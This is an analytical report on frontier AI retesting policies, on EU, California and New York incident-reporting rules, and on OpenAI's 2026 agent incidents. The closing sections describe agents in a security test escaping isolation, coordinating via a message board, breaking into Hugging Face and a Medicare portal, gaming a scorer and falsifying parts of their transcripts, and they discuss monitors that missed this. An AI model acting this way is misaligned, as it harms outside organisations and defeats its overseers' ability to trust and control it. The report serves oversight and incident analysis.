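OpenAI changed its main trigger for retesting from compute to deployment. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, it assesses new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold its existing safeguards do not cover. Models that reach the "High" threshold need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and those that reach "Critical" also need them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to deploy them. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI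 announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, because of the model's cybersecurity abilities.

By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered the original, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack by themselves.

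On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that a safety review must clear both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model from release.

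| Stage | Where people use the model | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In an environment isolated from the internet | Continual attacks on the isolation by teams of OpenAI's strongest models |
| Staff use | In employees' ordinary work | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can detect misconduct, before use begins |
| Public release | In products open to individuals and organisations | More alignment and safety tests, automated attacks on frontier models, and outside testing of the most capable ones |

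Alignment here means that the model behaves as its developers intend. Before its staff use a new model, OpenAI tests it for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays records of employees' past work with Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave in similar situations. Before public release, OpenAI reviews the alerts that its monitors raised during staff use.

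OpenAI wants a similar check during the research stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case, a rigorous argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. It paused some training in August and September and has since built a central system for halting models.

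Stage reviews catch a change that a compute trigger would miss. A model that moves from an isolated environment to an employee's computer has the same effective compute but can do far more damage. However, stage reviews reveal little about a model that stays at one stage for a long time while its tools and uses change.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires it to reassess its reports on covered models every six months and revise them after further training or new integrations, according to BlockPort's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI wrote the framework around European and Californian law.

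### Google DeepMind: early warnings

Google DeepMind's policy centres on critical capability levels, at which a model without extra protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Under version 3, from September 2025, the company assesses a model before its first external deployment and again after a meaningful gain in capability, according to the unofficial summary *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. Between assessments, it runs early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds below the critical levels. These thresholds keep the earlier idea of a buffer but no longer define it by a fixed multiple.

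Google DeepMind published version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. In an update to its earlier announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) says this version adds "tracked capability levels" in some areas, which gives the company another level to watch for besides the critical ones. That should help if the evaluations run often enough to catch a model between the two levels.

### Before staff use and before public release

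Developers used to focus their testing on public release. Anthropic's 2024 policy required models covered by its stronger deployment standard to pass intensive red-teaming before general access. It instead required access controls and monitoring for internal use and sufficiently trusted users. This makes sense if the main danger is misuse, because a company's employees are few, known and much less likely than the public to want help with a weapon.

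It makes less sense if the danger comes from the model's own actions. A trustworthy employee can still give a task to a model that takes a harmful shortcut. The model may also have more access inside the company than it would as a public product. At OpenAI, a model that staff use can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. A flaw in that model could affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and check later models.

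Tests before staff use should concentrate on whether the model stays within its limits and whether monitors would notice if it did not. Tests before public release must cover many more users and situations, including people who try to cause harm. Passing one set of tests is weak evidence that a model would pass the other, since it might resist every jailbreak and still exceed its permissions during a long coding task.

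Staff use also provides evidence that no earlier test can provide, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model. Few staff used the model and OpenAI could withdraw access quickly, so it was much better to discover the failures then than after a public launch. But the failures still happened in real work, after the tests that were supposed to come first.

All three companies now cover some internal use, but they do not cover it equally:

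- Anthropic's August risk report includes a section on its review before internal deployment. The public may learn about the risks only later, under the 30-day rule.
- OpenAI requires a safety review before staff use. The separate OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal deployments only in some cases, for risks that result from a model circumventing oversight.
- Google DeepMind extended its approach in September 2025 to large-scale internal deployments, for models that reach its critical levels in machine-learning research.

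The UK government has also shifted its attention to the period before release. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants legislation to include a speed limit on using AI to build its successors. He suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would leave time for testing at the point where Anthropic's current policy relies on the company's own judgement.

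### Fewer tests or better ones

Anthropic defended its change from testing every three months to every six by saying that the shorter interval made teams put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. By the earlier formula for expected time to discovery, a test every six months with an 80% chance of finding a flaw takes as long on average to find it as a test every three months with a 50% chance. Such an improvement is plausible when the original test is mediocre. But if testing every three months already finds a flaw more than two-thirds of the time, testing every six months can't match it, because even a perfect test would take three months on average to find the flaw.

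Anthropic's changelog gives no detection rates, so readers cannot tell whether the trade was worthwhile. The company made a similar argument in July 2026, when it allowed risk reports to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. It wants these reports to be more thorough than the system cards it publishes with new models, and to remain useful for several months.

OpenAI has relied more on automation. In 2025, The Decoder described reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led its preparedness work, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Automation can speed up a review without making it worse, but it does not give people more time to think of new tests or investigate odd results. OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.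 Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) accordingly combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, in which testers try to expose misaligned behaviour.

Critics object more to the discretion that came with the longer intervals than to the intervals themselves. Terms like "significantly more capable" and "meaningful" are much harder to audit than "fourfold" or "six months". Effective compute was never fully objective, since the developer estimated it, but it produced a number that others could dispute. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that version an improvement overall but criticises its continued reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) add that new laws increasingly treat these policies as a way to hold companies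 accountable. Vague wording in the policies could therefore weaken those laws too.

Anthropic promises that a third party will review roughly once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. It must obtain an external review of a risk report only if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that passes Anthropic's automated-research threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

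GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, proposes bringing back a fixed interval without rushing developers' own tests. Independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's would continuously assess internal monitoring, security controls and alignment. They would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could still choose when to run its own evaluations, but it would no longer be the only party deciding whether a change was large enough to report.

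## What the EU code of practice and US state laws require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all rewritten their own retesting policies and can do so again. Laws in the EU and two US states now set some minimum requirements. The most detailed requirements are in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The California and New York laws deal mainly with disclosure and incident reports. US federal guidance on the subject is voluntary.

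### Article 55 and the code

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most advanced models on the European market. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Providers must reduce systemic risks, keep these models secure, and evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

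Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets no testing interval and no deadline in days for reporting incidents. The code of practice sets both, but signing it is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, so the code's deadlines do not bind it, but it still has to obey Article 55.

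The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update it.

The chapter covers models, not the products that other companies build with them. A developer must consider foreseeable uses but does not have to test a particular hospital's agent.

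### When a developer must test again

The chapter has two levels of repeat testing. At the lighter level, developers run evaluations, which may be automated, throughout a model's life at trigger points they choose and justify in advance. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who has access to the model, what tools it can use or how much computing power it has when it runs.

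The second level is a full risk assessment, which a developer must complete before release and describe in a report to the AI Office. It must update both if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially weakened. Examples include:

- Further training, new tools or more computing power materially change what the model can do.
- People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
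- The model or a similar one has a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence casts doubt on the earlier tests, or much better test methods appear.

If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

These triggers cover much of what effective compute doesn't capture. A new tool can trigger a new assessment, and so can another company's near miss if the two models are similar. However, the developer decides whether a change is "material", so it keeps much of the discretion that critics dislike in the companies' own policies.

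A developer must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on any model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment.

The exception for unchanged models is a weakness, because a new jailbreak can make a model more dangerous without any change to the model. The trigger for new evidence should cover this case, but only if the developer notices the evidence. Developers may also reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so a six-monthly update does not prove that anyone has repeated the red-teaming. A buyer would need to ask which tests the developer reran.

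The chapter is more specific about how long testing should take, and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, including design, debugging and analysis. At that length, a developer that made a material change every month would be testing almost continuously.

### Outside testing

Developers must have independent outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model for each systemic risk. The evaluators need adequate time and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter allows a developer to do without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must count the missing tests as an additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

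The second exception could matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce. The European Commission has invited experts to a workshop on what qualifications and independence evaluators should have.

After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models. Developers may not normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

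The chapter also calls for "frequent red-teaming" of the developer's networks and buildings to find out whether an intruder could steal the model. Red-teaming of the model itself appears elsewhere, as one of several acceptable evaluation methods, along with a requirement to test safeguards against jailbreaks and similar attacks. A company could truthfully say that it red-teams frequently "under the EU code" and mean only its network security. Neither passage specifies how often red-teaming should happen.

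### A three-year interval for banks

European financial law does set a minimum testing frequency. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, authorities select the banks and other financial firms that must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. The testers study which attackers threaten the firm and imitate their methods against its live systems. The active phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and most of the firm's defenders do not know it is under way.

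This interval is far too long for testing the behaviour of a system that changes every month. The system would go through 36 versions between tests, and two or three updates would arrive during the 12 weeks of attacks. By the earlier formula, even tests with a 90% chance of finding a flaw would take an average of 669 days to find it, compared with 55 days for quarterly tests of the same quality. The formula also assumes that the flaw is still there when the testers arrive, but with monthly changes, many flaws could appear, do damage and disappear between tests.

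The interval makes more sense for testing the organisation. Because the defenders have no warning, the exercise shows whether they notice an attack, tell the right people and stop it. Those habits change more slowly than a model does, and a 12-week attack on live systems is too expensive and risky to repeat every month. But a well-drilled team may not know how to halt an agent that arrived after the last exercise. The team therefore needs a short containment drill whenever a new agent gets significant permissions.

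Besides a threat-led test every three years, DORA requires firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Authorities can ask a firm to undergo threat-led tests more or less often. A similar arrangement could work for AI, with automated tests after each change, a full assessment every six months and an occasional surprise attack on the whole organisation.

### How soon developers must report an incident

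Under the EU code, the deadline for an initial report depends on the harm to which the model directly or indirectly led:

- **Two days:** serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days:** a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
- **Ten days:** a person's death.
- **Fifteen days:** serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

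Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the response, and the root cause analysis can follow. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

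Article 73 of the AI Act sets similar deadlines for a different group, the providers of high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in employment, education and access to essential services. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover reports under Article 55.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the AI Office will receive some of the incident reports itself.

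California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The California Legislature's *SB53 artificial intelligence models* defines a critical safety incident much more narrowly than the EU defines a serious one. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
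- A catastrophic risk materialises. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The deadline for reporting incidents still differs. It is 72 hours in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and 15 days in California. Writing before the March amendments, Berman and Oberfield (2025) say in *Governor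 Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Under the bill that legislators passed in June 2025, the period could also start when a developer learned facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred, so a cautious developer would count from that earlier point.

| Rule | Scope | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
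|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, under Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | For breaching Article 55, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027 or August 2028 | 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Set by each member state |
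| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models, from January 2027 | 72 hours from determination | Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

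SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The state therefore gets regular information about models that the public has not seen.

### An agent disrupts a hospital

Suppose that in March 2027 an AI agent disrupts a hospital's systems (day 0) and a patient is injured as a result. The developer hears about the incident on day 3 and recognises the same day that its model was involved and that it had lost control of the agent. Suppose also that the EU, California and New York rules all apply.

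| Rule and type of harm | Clock starts | Clock ends |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Day 3 | Day 4 |
| EU code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Day 3 | Day 5 |
| RAISE Act | Day 3 | Day 6 |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | Day 3 | Day 8 |
| EU code, death | Day 3 | Day 13 |
| EU code, serious harm to health | Day 3 | Day 18 |
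| SB 53, otherwise | Day 3 | Day 18 |

Article 73 would not yet have any practical effect. Once it does, and if the agent counts as a high-risk system, the provider would have until day 5 to report a serious and irreversible disruption. If the hospital could not reach the provider, it would have to report the incident itself. Its staff would probably have noticed the disruption on day 0, in which case its report would be due on day 2.

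The choice of category can matter more than the date of discovery. If the hospital's staff restore everything from backups, the disruption may not be "irreversible", and the two-day limit may not apply. The five-day limit might apply if the agent broke into the systems, but perhaps not if it misused access that the hospital had given it. The developer might then have until day 18 to report the patient's injury. If nobody had been hurt, SB 53 might not require a report.

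A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by preparing to meet the shortest deadline that might apply and correcting the category later. The EU code makes this easier because developers may note in an initial report that some information is missing.

New York's reporting period could also start later than day 3. If it starts when the developer determines that the event was a critical safety incident, and lawyers take until day 10 to decide that, the report would be due on day 13. DORA limits this kind of delay for financial firms, which must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

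### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

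In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

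It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers incidents involving unreleased models. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exempts incidents during testing. The code, however, says that developers should manage risks throughout development. If the lawyers are right, the code's deadlines may have no legal force when an unreleased model escapes from a test and attacks another company. SB 53 has less of a gap because developers must state in their incident reports whether the event involved internal use of a model.

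According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed in response. Uuk also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to go beyond requests for information and, if necessary, impose fines or remove models from the market. The signatories want the EU to verify what companies report, since the strictest duties rest on the companies' own declarations.

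OpenAI has filed at least one incident report, about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over in the spring and used to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the report but would not say when it arrived. The public can't tell whether OpenAI filed it on time.

### Does meeting a deadline show maturity?

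A perfect record of on-time reports is some evidence that a company's incident response is mature. To send a useful report within two days, staff must be able to reconstruct events, know which authority to contact and have permission to contact it, which would be hard without a plan.

But the record doesn't show how quickly the company detects incidents. Suppose one developer discovers an incident on day 0 and reports it on day 3, while another discovers a similar incident on day 60 and reports it on day 61. Under a two-day limit, the first developer is late and the second is on time, although the authorities hear from the first 58 days sooner.

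Starting the clock when a company becomes aware of an incident can reward poor monitoring, because the company has no duty to report an incident it never discovers. But if the clock started with the incident itself, a company that found a year-old breach would already have missed the deadline and might be tempted to hide the breach. To encourage detection, the EU code also requires developers to monitor their models after release, look for incidents in media reports and databases, tell outsiders how to report problems, and have a security team that responds to alerts. A developer that neglected these duties could break the code even if it sent every report on time.

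"Aware" is also open to interpretation, and the code does not define it. An automated alert might sit unread for a week before an engineer opens it, and the engineer might need another week to convince a manager. A company could date its awareness from when the alert was sent, when the engineer opened it, or when the manager was convinced, so an auditor should check which date it uses.

Neither the EU code nor California requires incident reports to include the date of discovery. The EU code asks for the dates when the incident began and ended, and California asks for the date of the incident. An authority can therefore calculate the total delay between the incident and the report, but not how much of that delay came from slow detection and how much from slow notification. For example, the Australian government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data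 portal in June, and those two dates don't show which part of the process was slow.

If regulators required companies to report when each incident was discovered and who discovered it, they could measure both intervals. An auditor or buyer can already ask a company for this information. A company that usually learns of its incidents from customers or journalists has weak detection, even if it reports them promptly.

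## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking an internal security test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. Neither the EU code nor California's law requires companies to report the date they discovered an incident, but OpenAI later published that date for this case, along with the times of many other steps to the minute, so outsiders can measure its response in unusual detail.

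The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some of them left their test environment, communicated with one another and reached outside systems. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and others on GPT-5.6 Sol. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products.

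### From the first signs to the alert

The table combines dates from OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's disclosure, as described in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before or after the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents leave a stray file on a shared internal service, the first known case | 90 before |
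| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to get around its limits and fails | 72 before |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time, an internal team notices | 54 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | 22 before |
| 4 July | Agents' activity causes an outage of the internal service | 15 before |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after repairs | 12 before |
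| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 11 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 8 to 6 before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible | 3 before |
| 19 July | A new monitoring alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | – |
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers that its agents were probably the source and tells Hugging Face | 1 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 2 after |

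Time to detect is eight days if counted from the break-in at Hugging Face, and 72 days if counted from the first attempt to get around the limits. Either starting point is defensible, depending on whether the measure is meant to cover only the harm to Hugging Face or also the behaviour that led to it.

The end of the interval is also debatable. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. If that counts as discovery, OpenAI detected the problem in about 18 days and then took another 54 days to act on it. The distinction matters because slow detection and slow containment need different remedies. OpenAI's account suggests some of both, since some of its staff had seen the behaviour but did not recognise its significance.

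Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion five days after it began, three days before the company running the agents realised anything was wrong. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face initially reported access to limited datasets and credentials, published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and corrected a mistake about third parties on 30 July. Issuing an incomplete first notice is a reasonable way to meet a short deadline, because the people affected can start protecting themselves before the investigation is complete.

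The two companies' investigations were connected almost by accident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July to have some stolen credentials cancelled. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had taken them.

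### How long did containment take?

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those 5 hours and 34 minutes, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to part of the company's research systems. One agent completed its assigned task at 17:34.

Stopping the tests was only the first step in containment:

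- By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test.
- By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family.
- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model itself.
- On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

Time to contain was therefore under six hours or about ten days, depending on which step counts as containment. The last step also shows the value of an inventory, because responders can't be sure they have shut down a model unless they know where every copy is running.

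### Warnings that OpenAI handled separately

OpenAI had at least three chances to connect the events before its agents reached Hugging Face. The first came in late May, when the internal team noticed the messages and the internet access. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance.

The second was the alert on 27 June, which responders correctly traced to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the message board to move around the network. Although the monitoring had worked, the on-call staff made the wrong decision and advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The break-in at Hugging Face began 14 days later.

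The third was the outage, which OpenAI treated as a serious security incident. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the affected service, so they took it offline, cancelled credentials, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported a flaw to the software's maker. They did not establish why agents kept trying to get out. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July with particular holes closed, but agents found another and reached the internet through the service less than 47 hours later.

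Microsoft's recommended watch period might have helped. OpenAI resumed security tests the day after completing its main repairs. Running harmless tasks for a few days, and watching closely whether agents still looked for a way out, could have revealed that the behaviour persisted after the repairs. Stopping the run in June might also have prevented the intrusion, but this is less certain because the research model had learned some of the behaviour in training and could have repeated it in a later run.

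OpenAI accepts part of the blame. Its technical report says that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says more firmly that they "should have". *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) also concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

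Each response made some sense on its own. Staff can correctly judge whether an alert is genuine, or work out how to restore a service, without asking whether the same agents caused last month's problem. An organisation could score well on closing individual tickets and still miss a pattern like this one, so an auditor should check whether anyone compares incidents across teams.

### What the outside investigators could check

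METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a separate investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

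About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents divided up the work, gave one another assignments and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

The two accounts mostly agree about what happened but differ on the agents' main motive. OpenAI describes it as cheating by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's blog post partly supports this view, because it says most agents already had the answer and kept going because they believed the scorer would reject it. The motive affects the choice of fix, since hiding answers would do little to stop agents that were trying to fool the scorer.

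The two accounts also differ on whether agents tampered with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed had changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records or samples. Either way, investigators of such incidents need a log that agents can't alter to compare with the agents' own transcripts.

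The outside investigation provides almost no check on OpenAI's incident response. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues list a wider period, starting on 26 June, but say they concentrated on the same week. They did not examine the events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation or its planned remedies. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

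The evidence about the missed warnings of May and June, the response time on 19 July and the quality of the repairs therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped to validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired it. Nothing suggests that the dates are wrong, and OpenAI is unlikely to have invented them because several are embarrassing to the company. Even so, the outside investigation is much better evidence about the agents' behaviour than about OpenAI's readiness.

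### Was it an ordinary security failure?

Much of the incident involved ordinary security failures that could have happened without AI and have had standard remedies for years. Many of OpenAI's research tasks shared one set of credentials. One machine had a flaw that was already public, and Willison's timeline mentions accounts with more permissions than they needed. Staff saw an alert and let the activity continue. OpenAI says that agents working together "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

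This reading makes OpenAI's response look worse, because the company can't excuse ordinary failures by pointing to the novelty of the attackers. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins calls the announcement public relations first and an admission of fault second. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by contrast, few people seemed ready to acknowledge the incident's implications.

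Ordinary failures explain only part of the case. The agents also found flaws that nobody had known about, so patching known flaws quickly could not have closed every route. Hundreds of agents shared discoveries within hours, and no human attacker chose the target. The behavior came partly from training. OpenAI found runs in which a model had been rewarded for cheating by getting into places it was not supposed to reach. Better passwords and permissions would not remove that tendency.

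The most useful conclusion is probably that how hard the agents tried depended on their training and the test design, while ordinary security determined how far they got. A mature response has to address both, so it needs security staff who can read an agent's reasoning and researchers who know when to involve them.

### When the test causes the incident

Capability tests are meant to reveal danger before deployment, but in July one of OpenAI's tests harmed an outside company. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters and standing instructions that restrain its commercial products. This is a legitimate way to test, but it means that protection depends almost entirely on how well the test is isolated.

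The choice of tasks gave agents more reason to get around that isolation. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. Removing broken tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible, might therefore have prevented more trouble than adding another layer of isolation.

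OpenAI later found that adding its ordinary product safeguards, the system prompt and surrounding software, could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than 100-fold. This is reassuring about ordinary customers' use of the models, but it also means that a company's safety record in production is weak evidence about the risk in its laboratory.

OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run these monitors on the security tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. The security tests should probably have ranked high among those risks, because they had fewer safeguards and used a model chosen for its hacking ability.

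OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from this incident. A better test would use incidents the monitors' designers had never seen. A day's warning would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the alert of 27 June had already given the company two weeks' warning.

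Reading a small random sample of transcripts might have been enough to detect the problem. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If the total was 30,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 4% of them, and someone who read 74 random transcripts would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one from that group. The agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, so a reader would probably have recognised the problem. But to prevent the attack, someone would have had to read the transcripts while the tests were running.

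Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic and Meta said their models had also reached real systems during security tests, all of which involved the testing company Irregular.

Frequent testing therefore carries its own risk. If each test of a dangerous capability had an independent 1% chance of causing an outside incident, the chance of at least one incident in a year would be 4% with four tests and 41% with weekly tests. The 1% is invented, and good isolation could make it far smaller. But a developer that reports how often it tests should also explain how it contains and monitors the tests. Buyers who run aggressive tests on agents connected to real accounts face the same risk on a smaller scale.

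### The Medicare portal and the notice that arrived late

OpenAI notified Hugging Face quickly once it had made the connection, but the Australian government waited much longer to be told. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files. The portal held aggregate data on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said that the agent had not accessed any personal information.

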